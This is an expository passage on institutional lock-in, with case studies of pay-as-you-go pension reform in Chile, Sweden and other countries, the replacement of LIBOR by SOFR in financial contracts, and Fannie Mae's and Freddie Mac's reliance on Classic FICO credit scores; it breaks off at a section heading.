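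These groups differ from societies mainly in how quickly their members can learn and how little they lose by trying something new. A player who experiments loses a few cents and sees the result within a minute, whereas a mother had one chance with each daughter and could not undo severe binding. The players also had no buses to rebuild and no income that depended on the old choice. But Centola's players had a harder task than the Swedes or the Chinese reformers in one respect, because they met one partner at a time and could not hold a meeting, sign a pledge or pass a law. A society that can do those things may not need a quarter of its members to accept losses by changing first, if people believe the others will keep to the agreement.

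## Public pensions and the persistence of political institutions

A government can solve a coordination problem by ordering everyone to change together, as Sweden did with a law that moved its drivers to the other side of the road in one morning. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) acknowledged this in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, citing Britain's adoption of metric units, which had relatively low switching costs. But he argued that where switching costs are high, political institutions are even more prone to lock-in than technologies are.

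### Pierson's argument

Pierson built on the economist Douglass North, whose 1990 book had applied Arthur's ideas to institutions. North asked why poor countries so often fail to catch up by copying the practices of rich ones. He answered that people adapt to the institutions they already have. If a country's rules reward piracy, people invest in becoming good pirates, and those skills would be worth less under better rules. Institutions also depend on each other, much like the matching parts in David's account of the typewriter. A country that copied another's bankruptcy law would gain little without judges who could apply it and banks that kept suitable records.

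Pierson thought these effects were especially strong in politics, partly because political action usually requires many people to act together. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job on their own, but a voter who dislikes every party can do little alone. Founding a new party takes money and work before it has members to support it, and people hesitate to join a party they expect to lose.

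Laws also bind people who disagree with them, so dissatisfied citizens usually cannot leave as dissatisfied customers can. American mortgage lenders were similarly bound when rules required them to use one credit score. People in power can also rewrite the rules to stay in power, so a small political advantage can grow into a large one.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in politics than in markets. A firm with a poor product loses customers to its rivals, but a badly run ministry seldom has rivals, and nobody can judge it by its prices or profits. Years may pass before voters feel the effects of a law, and by then they may not know which law was responsible. Politicians who face an election soon have little reason to impose sacrifices now for later benefits. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social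 Security, the American public pension, because he saw their state in 2010 as "some other guy's problem."

Legislators often deliberately make institutions hard to change. Pierson draws on the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that politicians expect their opponents to win power eventually. They therefore design agencies that the next government cannot easily control, even if this means giving up control themselves.

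Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better technology can subsidize its early users and recover the money later. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital to build one. Liebowitz and Margolis also take for granted the property rights and capital markets that make such investments possible, which are themselves institutions that somebody had to create.

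This reply is convincing, but Pierson offers little evidence that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or 0.5 percent for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at least a century after their founding. These associations lasted a long time, but the study does not compare their longevity with that of companies, and an association can also last because people still want what it provides.

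Pierson concedes that such theories are hard to test, because there are few countries to compare and they differ in many ways. Another common complaint is that path dependence makes society look frozen. He attributes this complaint to the political scientist Kathleen Thelen's *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics* (1999) and calls it "sensible and useful". Public pensions are a good test of both the theory and the complaint, because political scientists often use them as the main example of an institution that resists change, yet many governments have changed them.

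### Why one generation would pay twice

Many public pensions are pay-as-you-go, which means this month's contributions pay this month's pensions. Suppose a country has 4 million workers, who each pay 500 euros a month, and 2 million pensioners, who each receive 1,000. Everyone works for 40 years and is retired for 20. Ignoring interest, workers could therefore fund the same pension by putting 500 euros a month into their own savings accounts.

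If workers put their 500 euros a month into their own savings, nobody would be paying the 2 million people who have already retired. The workers would have to pay another 500 euros a month to support them, 1,000 in all, and would still get only one pension each. Schludi (2001), in *The Politics of Pensions in European Social Insurance Countries*, calls this the double payment problem. Good investment returns would reduce it but not remove it. If saving 300 euros a month were enough, workers would pay 800 during the change, compared with 500 now, and only their successors would benefit, by paying 300. The government could borrow the money instead, but later taxpayers would pay the interest.

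The burden grows as the scheme gets older. Suppose the scheme began with no pensioners and each year of contributions earns a pension of 25 euros a month. Suppose also that the government closes the scheme but honours every right already earned.

| Years before closure | Pensions still owed (euros) | Highest monthly cost per worker after closure (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 billion | 12.50 |
| 10 | 235 billion | 125 |
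| 20 | 440 billion | 250 |
| 60 | 720 billion | 500 |

Closing the scheme soon after it starts is cheap because nobody has earned much of a pension yet. After 60 years, every retiree has contributed for a full career, so the cost of closing it has peaked, and the last payment is almost 60 years away. Voters would bear the cost immediately, while most of the benefit would go to people too young to vote or not yet born.

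These accumulated promises differ from a sunk investment such as the household's old boiler. A worker's contributions are gone, but the government still owes the worker a pension. The extra payment is a transfer between groups, like the compensation British railways owed the owners of coal wagons. Cancelling the promises would save each worker 500 euros a month and cost each pensioner 1,000.

People who have been promised pensions also defend those promises. Schludi notes that trade unions tend to regard pensions as deferred wages, and that older workers are often their most influential members. In 1994 Silvio Berlusconi's government in Italy tried to impose rapid cuts without the unions' agreement and failed. The next government negotiated a reform with union leaders, who put it to a vote of their members in 1995. It won 65 percent of the vote, and 91 percent among pensioners, because it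 would be phased in so slowly that pensioners and older workers would lose almost nothing and younger workers would bear most of the losses.

### Chile's change by decree

Chile switched fully from public pensions to individual accounts run by private companies in 1981, when its public pensions were more than half a century old. Before the switch, it had three main programmes and more than 30 smaller ones, each with its own rules. According to Kritzer's *Privatizing Social Security* (1996), public opinion leaned toward merging them into a standard pay-as-you-go scheme. The military government of Augusto Pinochet chose individual accounts instead.

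Existing members had five years to choose between the systems (Kritzer 1981). Those who switched got an 18 percent pay rise, worth about 11 percent after their new contributions, and the government abolished the employers' contribution. From the end of 1982, new employees had to join the accounts. The government let the armed forces and the national police, the groups on which it most depended, keep their own pensions.

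The dictatorship could ignore people who objected to the change, but even it could not avoid the double payment, and it left much of the cost to later governments. Workers who switched received bonds for the pension rights they had already earned, which the government would pay out with interest when they retired. To help cover the transition, the government had built up a budget surplus of about 5.5 percent of GDP, partly by selling state companies. According to Kritzer's article, public spending on the old system will end in about 2050.

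The accounts have long outlasted the dictatorship, which ended in 1990. *Chile's Next Generation Pension Reform* (2008) reports that by the end of 2007 the private companies managed $111 billion, about 64 percent of Chile's GDP. But the share of account holders who were paying in fell from 76 percent in 1983 to 54 percent in 2007, and people with irregular or informal work could expect small pensions. In 2008, 27 years after the change, almost nobody had retired on savings from an account alone. This supports Pierson's point about how slowly people learn whether a policy works.

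Chile's elected governments responded by supplementing the private accounts. A 2008 law created a basic universal state-funded pension. In March 2025 President Gabriel Boric signed a law under which employers will eventually contribute 8.5 percent of wages on top of the workers' 10 percent (MercoPress, *Boric signs Chile's pension reform into law*, 2025). Employers began contributing 1 percent in August 2025. According to DLA Piper (2025), nine-tenths of this went to a new public fund and the rest to workers' accounts. The opposition had to accept a larger role for the state, but the system is still essentially one of private accounts, as Pension Policy International notes.

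### Sweden's change by agreement

Sweden reformed its pensions with the consent of parties that had once fought bitterly over them. In 1959 the Social Democrats pushed through an earnings-related pension (ATP) that paid a full pension after 30 years of work, based on the 15 best years. Kangas, Lundberg and Ploug (2010), in *Three Routes to Pension Reform*, describe ATP as a "sacred symbol" for the party. By the late 1970s the party's leaders knew that contributions would not cover the promised benefits, but any cut risked looking like a surrender to the right.

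In 1991 Sweden's new centre-right government invited every party in parliament to join a working group on pensions but excluded trade unions and employers. If the parties shared responsibility, none could gain politically by blaming another. The Social Democrats insisted on calling the result a reform of the ATP pension, and the group kept familiar terms to make it easier for party members to accept. Parliament approved the principles in 1994 and passed most of the legislation in 1998. A deep recession had helped persuade the parties to act, and Schludi adds that union opposition was weaker because blue-collar workers stood to lose less than white-collar workers.

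The new system mostly uses notional accounts, which record each worker's contributions and a rate of return set by a formula but contain no money. Someone who retires with 240,000 euros on record and a remaining life expectancy of 20 years gets 12,000 a year. If life expectancy at that age rises to 24 years, the same record gives 10,000 a year. Pensions therefore fall as life expectancy rises, without a vote in parliament. The working group wanted a system that could survive "without continuous political intervention", which resembles Moe's description of politicians who limit their own future choices as well as their opponents'.

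These accounts avoid the double payment because current contributions still pay for current pensions. Centre-right parties and the media had wanted much more of the money to go into real savings, but Kangas and colleagues report that the rights people had already earned stopped the more radical plans. Sweden did add a small savings account for each worker, which it could afford partly because ATP had accumulated large reserves. In 1995 Sweden's public pension system had assets worth 25.8 percent of GDP, compared with 1.1 percent in Germany and nothing in Italy.

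Sweden's politicians completely changed the formula for pensions but made only slight changes to where the money came from. The reform took most of a decade, but the parties that had helped write it had no obvious interest in repealing it. In Chile, by contrast, politicians were still arguing about the dictatorship's pension accounts more than 40 years after it introduced them.

### Why governments can take accounts back

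In 1994 the World Bank urged governments to rely mainly on savings accounts and keep pay-as-you-go pensions as a safety net, as *The World Bank’s ‘Averting the Old-Age Crisis’ revisited, 32 years on* recounts. Hungary created compulsory private accounts alongside its public pension in the late 1990s, a reform that the World Bank's *Pension Reform in Europe* compares with those of Poland, Argentina and Bolivia. A later Hungarian government took most of the accounts back into the state system.

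The double payment problem also works in reverse, which helps explain why that was possible. Suppose the country with 4 million workers lets each of them put 125 of their 500 euros a month into a private account. Pensions still cost as much as before, so the government has to find 6 billion euros a year elsewhere. If it abolishes the accounts, it gets the 6 billion a year back immediately, and perhaps the savings already in them. In exchange it owes larger pensions, but most of these fall due decades later.

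A politician who thinks only as far as the next election therefore has reason to leave a pay-as-you-go scheme alone and to raid a savings scheme. Short time horizons make the pay-as-you-go scheme hard to leave, but the accounts in a savings scheme need some other protection, such as strong property rights, a court that will enforce them, or enough voters who regard the money as their own. Chile's accounts survived although its governments faced a similar temptation, so the temptation alone does not determine whether a savings scheme lasts.

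### Slow change

Chile and Sweden both passed laws that replaced old rules, but much institutional change is less visible. Research used to focus on how institutions constrain people, but Capoccia notes that recent work examines how institutions change, often gradually and from within. Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney are the best-known writers on this kind of change, and pensions provide examples of the main forms they describe.

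| Form of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | People add new rules and leave the old ones in place. | Chile put a basic state pension on top of its private accounts. |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect. | Rising wages carried more and more Swedes above the ATP ceiling. |
| Conversion | People use an existing institution in a new way. | Finland kept its earnings-related scheme but changed how it calculates pensions. |
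| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones. | Sweden replaced the ATP formula with notional accounts. |

Drift can change a pension greatly even if parliament does nothing. Suppose a scheme pays 65 percent of earnings up to a ceiling of 30,000 euros a year. A worker who earns 30,000 gets 19,500. If wages double and nobody raises the ceiling, a worker in the same job earns 60,000 and still gets 19,500, which is less than a third of earnings. Workers will look for another pension to make up the difference, as many Swedes did.

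In Finland, employers and unions negotiated the pension changes themselves, and parliament largely accepted what they had agreed. The changes came in steps, none of which looked like the end of the old system. In the early 1990s, during a severe recession, employees began contributing 3 percent of their wages as a temporary measure, which became permanent a year later. A 1995 law based pensions on the last ten years of a job instead of the last four, and a 2002 agreement extended this to the whole career.

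Denmark had no large earnings-related state pension. In 1991 the metalworkers' union and its employers agreed to set up a savings-based pension for the union's members, and other unions copied it. Contributions to such schemes rose from about 0.9 percent of income in 1993 to between 10 and 16 percent, depending on the type of work, by the time Kangas and colleagues wrote. Over the same years the state made more than half of the national pension dependent on a person's other income. Denmark therefore moved much of its pension provision into savings without deciding to do so in one law.

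### Whether lock-in is the right word

Kangas and colleagues criticize theories that emphasize the "stickiness" of institutions, because social policy has often changed. They also found that Denmark, Finland and Sweden had arrived by different routes at surprisingly similar relationships between earnings and pensions. If early choices had locked these countries in, their pensions should have remained more different. However, each country reformed its pensions through much the same process it had used to create them. In Sweden, political parties decided on pensions in parliament, while in Finland, unions and employers negotiated them.

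Pierson answers such criticism by arguing that path dependence allows "bounded change", in which earlier choices rule out some options and leave others open. In *Comment les institutions évoluent* (2013), Thelen objects to separating long periods of stability too sharply from short bursts of change, but her accounts of layering and conversion retain part of the argument about increasing returns. Anyone can apply the phrase "bounded change" afterwards to whatever happened, so to test the idea, researchers have to say in advance which changes should be difficult.

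The double payment problem implies that governments should find it much easier to change the pension formula in an old pay-as-you-go scheme than to replace the scheme with savings. The five countries Schludi studied fit this prediction well. In 1988 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, projected that pensions under existing law would eventually take more than 35 percent of GDP in Italy and more than 30 percent in Austria and Germany. After a decade of reforms, forecasters expected spending to stay far below 20 percent of GDP throughout the European Union until 2050. Yet none of the five countries replaced pay-as-you-go with savings. Germany began to subsidize private saving of up to 4 percent of income, but its government failed to make it compulsory.

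Latin America fits this pattern less well. Ten other countries there adopted some form of Chile's model between 1993 and 2008, and several that were not military dictatorships, including Mexico and El Salvador, closed their public schemes to new workers. Some governments will therefore accept the double payment. It would also be smaller where a public scheme had covered few workers, because the government would have promised less.

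"Lock-in" accurately describes pay-as-you-go financing, in which current contributions pay current pensions, because each year of new promises makes the practice harder to leave. The term is misleading for a whole pension system, since governments have changed nearly every rule in some of them. Even pay-as-you-go financing can be left gradually through layering, which adds a new scheme alongside the old one. Danish workers in effect paid twice, because they saved for their own pensions while still paying taxes for other people's state pensions. But their savings contributions began at under 1 percent of income and rose over many years, so they never had to pay the whole cost at once.

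## The replacement of LIBOR in financial contracts

Loans and other financial contracts can bind people for decades. For many years, a large share of the world's financial contracts depended on one set of interest rates, the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR). American regulators were warning of its weak foundations by 2013, but replacing it in dollar contracts took another ten years.

LIBOR was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from each other without collateral. Every working day a panel of banks estimated the rate they would have to pay, and an administrator calculated LIBOR from their estimates. A bank could submit an estimate without having borrowed anything. The administrator published 35 versions, one for each combination of five currencies and seven loan lengths.

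Suppose a company borrows $10 million and agrees to pay three-month LIBOR plus 2 percentage points. If LIBOR is 3 percent, the company pays 5 percent a year, or $125,000 for the quarter. If LIBOR rises to 4 percent, it pays $150,000 for the next quarter. The company and its lender don't have to argue about the going rate, because they can both look it up.

*Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, by two economists who helped lead official work on the reform (Duffie and Stein, 2015), traces LIBOR to a group of London banks that introduced it in 1969 to attract borrowers such as the Shah of Iran. In the United States, each bank had previously based its loans on a "prime rate" that it set itself, so customers had to shop around.

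LIBOR was a reference number, not a measured target, because nobody was told to make it as high or as low as possible. But the banks on the panel could gain by biasing it. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a bank that reported paying high rates looked weak, so some banks understated their borrowing costs. Banks also held contracts that paid more if LIBOR moved in a particular direction, and some traders asked the staff who submitted the estimates to adjust them in that direction. In March 2006, a Barclays trader wrote, "We need low 1M and 3M libor," referring to the one-month and three-month rates.

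Courts have struggled to decide when such an estimate is dishonest. Tom Hayes, a former trader, spent five and a half years in prison for conspiring to rig LIBOR, but the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in July 2025. According to 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025), the judge had told the jury that an estimate influenced by trading interests was automatically not genuine, instead of letting the jury decide.

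### How trading collected around one number

Banks had a good reason to lend at LIBOR. A bank that funds a ten-year fixed-rate loan by borrowing for three months at a time will lose money if its borrowing costs rise. If the borrower pays LIBOR instead, the bank's income rises roughly in step with those costs.

By the time Duffie and Stein wrote, however, the derivatives market was much larger than this lending. The main kind of derivative was the interest-rate swap, in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a variable rate such as LIBOR. Dollar swaps had a notional value of about $107 trillion, of which 65 percent used LIBOR. Notional value is the sum on which the two sides calculate interest, and the money that changes hands is far smaller.

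Most people who traded swaps wanted to protect themselves against changes in general interest rates, or to bet on them. They had no particular use for the part of LIBOR that reflected the health of banks, but they used LIBOR because its market was the most liquid, so they could trade large amounts quickly and cheaply without moving the price. Liquidity is a network effect, since each new trader makes it easier for the others to find someone to trade with. Dealers then created futures and options based on LIBOR, which made it even more useful.

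Duffie and Stein describe the result as a coordination problem. Many traders might have preferred a rate without bank risk, but none wanted to be the only one to leave the busiest market.

After the crisis, central banks' policies left banks with plenty of cash, so they did less of the borrowing from each other that LIBOR was supposed to measure. Even in a broader market that included borrowing from investors, a sample covering slightly under half of the market showed only about $1 billion of three-month borrowing on a typical day. Andrew Bailey, then head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator that oversaw LIBOR, reported in *The future of LIBOR* (2017) that the panel banks had made just fifteen potentially qualifying transactions in all of 2016 for one combination of currency and loan length, yet the administrator still published that rate every business day.

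### What one basis point was worth

Suppose a trader has swaps on $50 billion, paying a fixed 4 percent a year and receiving three-month LIBOR. If LIBOR is 4 percent, each side owes $500 million for the quarter and the payments cancel. If somebody pushes LIBOR up by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), to 4.01 percent, the trader receives $501.25 million and gains $1.25 million. On a position of $100 million, the same push would be worth only $2,500. The liquidity that attracted honest traders also made it possible to build positions large enough to profit from a tiny bias in the rate.

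Banks as a whole had larger sums at stake. *How Benchmark Competition Would Benefit Financial Markets*, by the legal scholar Sue Guan on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites research estimating that a 25-basis-point change could have brought Citigroup $936 million in interest revenue in one quarter, and JPMorgan $337 million.

Duffie and Stein thought that calculating LIBOR from actual loans instead of estimates was necessary but not enough, because a bank could still profit from manipulating the rate. If the trader's bank deliberately overpaid by one basis point on $1 billion of three-month borrowing, it would lose only $25,000 to gain $1.25 million. They therefore thought that most derivatives should move to a rate based on a much larger market.

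### A replacement that few people used

In 2014 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of regulators and central banks, recommended strengthening LIBOR while developing alternatives to it. That November the US Federal Reserve convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC) to find a replacement for dollar LIBOR. The committee estimated that about $200 trillion of contracts used the dollar rate, ten times the annual output of the United States (ARRC, 2023).

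The committee rejected other rates based on unsecured bank borrowing, because there is little such borrowing in normal times and even less in a crisis. In June 2017 it unanimously chose what became the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR, which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight with US government debt as collateral. The New York Fed began publishing SOFR in April 2018, and ARRC's *Transition from LIBOR* reports that the underlying transactions regularly exceed $1 trillion a day.

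That volume makes SOFR much harder to bias. A manipulator who overpaid on $1 trillion every night to raise SOFR's three-month average by one basis point would lose about $25 million, 20 times what the trader in the example stood to gain. A manipulator might need to influence only part of the market, but the same is true of LIBOR.

The attempt to strengthen LIBOR went less well. LIBOR's administrator required banks to base their estimates on transactions when they had any, but they still had to rely on judgement for most estimates. Some banks left the panels, even though regulators urged them to stay.

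The FCA had spent years persuading banks to keep submitting estimates for LIBOR. Bailey described these efforts publicly for the first time on July 27, 2017, when the FCA was planning to end them. The banks were willing to continue until the end of 2021, but Bailey would not guarantee that LIBOR would exist after that. According to the ARRC, most users had not taken earlier warnings seriously, and many now began to see a move away from LIBOR as necessary.

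The date was credible partly because LIBOR could end without the FCA banning anything. Many of the banks wanted to stop supplying estimates that they could not check against real loans, and European law did not let regulators compel them indefinitely. If a few left, others would probably follow. Bailey also had a precedent in Switzerland. People there had known for some time that a rate called TOIS would not survive, but serious work on its replacement began only once an end date was agreed.

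Even so, the use of dollar LIBOR continued to grow. ARRC's *Progress Report* (2021) estimated that outstanding contracts rose from $199 trillion at the end of 2016 to $223 trillion at the end of 2020. For maturities above three years, SOFR swaps amounted to less than 2 percent of LIBOR swaps. About two-thirds of the companies that answered a committee survey said their banks were not offering an alternative to LIBOR.

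### Why the date mattered, and why it was slow to work

Bailey's conversations with users suggest why they kept using LIBOR despite its known weakness and an available alternative. The reasons they gave most often were that others used it and that the alternatives were less established and less liquid.

Suppose a company wants a five-year swap in 2018. A LIBOR swap costs $5,000 to arrange and a SOFR swap costs $20,000, because few people trade SOFR. SOFR suits the company better, but that advantage is worth only $3,000 to it, so it is still $12,000 better off with LIBOR. If everybody used SOFR, a SOFR swap would also cost $5,000 and the company would prefer it. This is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described. LIBOR's vulnerability to manipulation hardly affects the decision, because one company's switch to SOFR would barely reduce that vulnerability.

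Suppose that sorting out the contract will cost the company $40,000 if LIBOR ends before the swap does. If the company puts the chance of that at 10 percent, the expected cost is $4,000 and it still chooses LIBOR. It switches only if it puts the chance above 30 percent. A credible end date can therefore lead a company to switch when years of criticism have not. Each company that switches also makes SOFR cheaper for the next one. Once a SOFR swap costs $10,000, a company switches if it puts the chance above 5 percent.

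A distant date has no such effect on short contracts. A company that signed a one-year LIBOR contract in 2019 could believe Bailey's speech and still lose nothing. At the end of 2020, about $79 trillion of the $223 trillion was in two kinds of derivatives that would almost all expire before the middle of 2023. But short maturities cannot explain why traders also kept choosing LIBOR for long swaps. According to ARRC, many firms appeared to be waiting for the new market to develop, but it could not develop while they waited.

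Sterling users moved sooner. SONIA, the overnight rate replacing sterling LIBOR, accounted for a little over 45 percent of sterling swap trading in the first half of 2019 (Bailey, 2019, *LIBOR*). Bailey warned his audience in New York to assume that LIBOR would be gone after 2021, which he said was "not a low-probability tail event".

### What old contracts said would happen

Regulators could not simply let LIBOR stop, because so many existing contracts depended on it. A fallback clause says what the parties will use if a rate is unavailable. Most LIBOR contracts had clauses that would work if the rate failed to appear for a few days, but few had planned for its permanent end. ARRC's review found these typical arrangements:

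| Contract | Typical old fallback | Likely result if LIBOR ended |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | Ask several banks for quotes. | If the banks refused, nobody would know what to pay. |
| Business loans | Ask banks, then use a rate close to the prime rate. | The borrower would pay considerably more. |
| Floating-rate notes (bonds whose interest varies) | Ask banks, then keep using the last LIBOR. | The interest would become fixed. |
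| Adjustable-rate mortgages | Let the holder of the loan choose a new rate. | The parties might dispute how to adjust the other terms. |

Rewriting the clauses was often impractical because many bonds, and many loans shared among several lenders, could be changed only if every bondholder or lender agreed. Anyone who would profit from the old clause had a reason to refuse.

The derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, wrote a standard clause that firms could adopt by signing a protocol. Once two firms had both signed, the clause applied to their existing contracts with each other. If 100 firms all trade with one another, amending their contracts pair by pair would take 4,950 agreements, while a protocol takes only 100 signatures. By March 12, 2021, 13,540 parties had signed ISDA's protocol.

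The new clause replaced dollar LIBOR with SOFR plus a fixed amount. The fixed amount was necessary because LIBOR included a charge for bank risk and was usually higher than SOFR. If the difference were a quarter of a percentage point, switching a $10 million loan to SOFR alone would transfer $25,000 a year from the lender to the borrower. With the fixed amount added, neither side should gain much from the change on average.

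A fallback clause is a gateway between the old rate and the new one, and like the railways' steam hoists, it reduces the pressure to switch. If the clause cuts the cost of LIBOR's end from $40,000 to $8,000, the company in the example would choose a LIBOR swap even if it knew LIBOR would end. Fallback clauses made it safe to end LIBOR, but something else had to stop people from writing new LIBOR contracts.

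### Closing the old market

In November 2020, American bank regulators told banks to stop entering new dollar LIBOR contracts as soon as practicable, and no later than the end of 2021. On March 5, 2021, LIBOR's administrator announced that the most widely used dollar versions would end on June 30, 2023. The 18-month extension past the date in Bailey's speech was meant for existing contracts. An estimated 67 percent of dollar LIBOR contracts by value would mature before the new date, leaving $74 trillion outstanding.

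Trading between swap dealers changed more abruptly. Dealers trade with each other through brokers, who had treated LIBOR as the standard rate. A subcommittee advising the American derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, recommended that brokers change this convention on July 26, 2021 (CFTC 2021). On that day the brokers replaced ordinary LIBOR swaps with SOFR swaps. The change did not cover trades between dealers and their customers, according to National Law Review (2021).

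Everyone could switch to SOFR on the same morning and expect others to do the same, as drivers did when Sweden switched to driving on the right. By December, SOFR's share had risen to between 80 and 100 percent of swap trading between dealers and was about 40 percent of all swap trading, adjusted for risk, according to ARRC's *Year-End Progress Report* (2021). The volume of SOFR swaps had risen more than 600 percent since the March report.

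The approaching ban on new LIBOR contracts probably contributed to this rise. But the volume of SOFR futures, which faced the same deadline and were not part of the July change, grew by only 70 percent over roughly the same period. The comparison is imperfect because SOFR futures already had a large market in March, which left less room for rapid growth. Still, the timing and size of the shift among dealers make it likely that the new convention mattered a great deal.

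Business loans took longer to switch. SOFR is an overnight rate, so a borrower who pays an average of it over three months may not know the interest due until the end, whereas a borrower paying LIBOR knew the rate in advance. Three days after the dealers switched, the committee endorsed Term SOFR, a forward-looking version calculated from trading in SOFR derivatives. The dealers' switch helped make Term SOFR possible, since nobody could calculate a reliable term rate until enough people traded the derivatives. Several banks quickly began offering loans based on it. In October 2021, syndicated lending to riskier companies at SOFR was 6 percent as large as similar lending at LIBOR, and by November it was 17 percent.

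Some old contracts still had no usable fallback, including many bonds whose holders could not all agree on a new rate. New York and Alabama passed laws to deal with them, and the US House of Representatives approved a national bill in December 2021 by 415 votes to 9, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal LIBOR Transition Legislation* (2022). The LIBOR Act became law in March 2022. The U.S. Code's *LIBOR contracts* section inserts a replacement rate chosen by the Federal Reserve Board into contracts that lack a workable fallback, without the consent of every party that private negotiation would have required. The Act left people free to choose other rates for new contracts.

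The last dollar panel ended on June 30, 2023. To give the remaining contracts more time, the administrator continued to publish three dollar versions of LIBOR until September 30, 2024, in a "synthetic" form that used a formula instead of banks' estimates. The Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) confirms that all 35 versions have ceased, and estimates that contracts worth $400 trillion across all currencies once used them.

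### The cost, and the warnings about SOFR

ARRC puts the cost of leaving dollar LIBOR at "billions of dollars and millions of hours of work" for private firms. The committee alone had 12 working groups involving more than 400 firms, organizations and agencies, and it produced more than 60 publications. The expense was small relative to the $200 trillion of contracts involved, since even $10 billion would be only half a basis point of that amount. But ARRC thinks firms could have avoided much of the work by writing proper fallback clauses into their original contracts.

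ARRC attributes the dependence on LIBOR to many separate decisions over many years. Few of the people who made them asked whether LIBOR was suitable for use on such a scale. Its closing report therefore urges firms to investigate any rate before adopting it rather than rely on its provider's assurances. Some companies had begun offering new rates based on banks' short-term borrowing, with auditors' statements that these met international standards. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, reviewed several of these rates and disagreed. FSB (2023) warns that such rates have the same inherent weaknesses as LIBOR.

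The committee also wants Term SOFR to be used mainly for business loans. Term SOFR depends on a busy market in ordinary SOFR derivatives. If most traders moved to Term SOFR because they found it convenient, that market would shrink, and a large volume of contracts would again depend on a small volume of trading. Each trader would have little reason to worry about this, so the company that publishes Term SOFR has written the committee's limits into its licences.

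Guan doubts that replacing one dominant rate with another is the right solution. SOFR does not rise with banks' own borrowing costs as LIBOR did, so it protects lenders less well. Guan would prefer several competing rates, so that if one failed, its users could move to another that already had an active market. Duffie and Stein had also wanted to keep an improved LIBOR for bank lending alongside a safer rate for derivatives. But liquidity draws traders toward a single rate, so competition might not last without official support. Bailey questioned how much protection banks still needed, given how little they now borrowed in the market that LIBOR measured.

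SOFR is now the dominant dollar rate, and its liquidity gives people the same kind of reason to keep using it that they once had to keep using LIBOR. The committee therefore recommends fallback clauses for SOFR too. Under ISDA's standard contract, the first fallback is a replacement recommended by the Federal Reserve, the second is another overnight bank rate, and the third is the Federal Reserve's own target rate. The second and third move so closely with SOFR that contracts could switch to them without adjustment for the difference.

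## Credit scores in American mortgage lending

American mortgage lenders had less choice about credit scores than companies had about LIBOR, because a company that disliked LIBOR could pay extra for a contract based on another rate. For more than two decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy most ordinary American mortgages, accepted only an old version of the FICO score, now called Classic FICO. Much of this lock-in came from a rule that one regulator could change. Even so, eight years passed between the law that required the regulator to consider other scores and the day every lender could use one.

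### What a credit score predicts

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. The Fair Isaac Corporation, known as FICO, calculates its scores from the files of three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which record people's debts and whether they paid on time.

To build a score, developers check which people in a large set of old credit files later defaulted. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people with a recent missed payment defaulted within two years, compared with 30 of 1,000 similar people without one. A recent missed payment should then lower a borrower's score by a lot. The developers estimate the weights of many such facts together and convert the total to a scale, which is 300 to 850 for mortgage scores.

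Classic FICO ranks borrowers quite well by risk of default. Glowacki, Huff and Ludden studied 45 million mortgages for the actuarial firm Milliman in *“Lender choice” introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting* (2025). They counted a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind. The default rate was 13.6 percent for scores below 640, 5.5 percent for scores from 700 to 719, and 1.1 percent for scores of 780 or more.

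The score is much less useful for predicting how many borrowers will default in total. Loans made in 2018 had an average score of 747 and a default rate of 6 percent, while loans made in 2021 had an average score of 756 and a default rate of 1.6 percent. The pandemic accounts for much of the difference, and no one could have predicted it from credit files in 2018.

### What the industry built on one score

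Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, which can then lend the money again. They package the loans into securities and tell investors the borrowers' credit scores, as the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, explains. The two companies have relied on the Classic FICO score since the late 1990s (Glowacki and Huff, 2026, *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*). For decades they required it for every borrower who had a score, according to *Credit Scores* (2026) by their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA).

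Other parts of the industry came to depend on the same score. The two companies use it in their underwriting software and in the price grids that set their upfront fees. A borrower who moves up a band might save half a percent of the loan, or $1,500 on a $300,000 mortgage. Private mortgage insurers also refer to the score in their requirements. Investors have used it for decades to model the payments they will receive, according to Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2024).

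Mortgage investors have built models around Classic FICO scores, and these complementary investments are hard to replace. An investor may know from long experience how loans with a Classic FICO score of 700 behave when interest rates fall. That experience is little help with loans that score 700 on a new scale, unless somebody works out what the old loans would have scored on it.

### Why a lender could not switch alone

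Two newer scores were available by the early 2020s: FICO 10T, from FICO, and VantageScore 4.0, from a company owned by the three credit bureaus. Both consider how a borrower's debts have changed over time, whereas Classic FICO uses a single snapshot, and both include rent payments when the bureaus have a record of them.

Suppose a lender with $30 million preferred one of these scores. It could make 100 loans of $300,000 and keep them, but its money might be tied up for as long as 30 years. If it sold the loans to Fannie Mae, it could make another 100 almost immediately, but only if it had used Classic FICO. It could also buy the score it preferred, but it would then pay for two scores, and most of the benefit of better predictions would go to Fannie Mae, which bears much of the loss when a borrower defaults.

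This differs from an ordinary network effect because lenders that wanted to sell mortgages to the two largest buyers had no alternative, even if all lenders agreed to switch.

The rule also protected FICO from price competition. FICO's fee rose from about $0.60 a score in 2018 to $4.95 in 2025, according to an article in National Mortgage News. Lenders complained, but none would give up the sale of a $300,000 loan to avoid a $4.95 fee.

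### From the 2018 law to a second score

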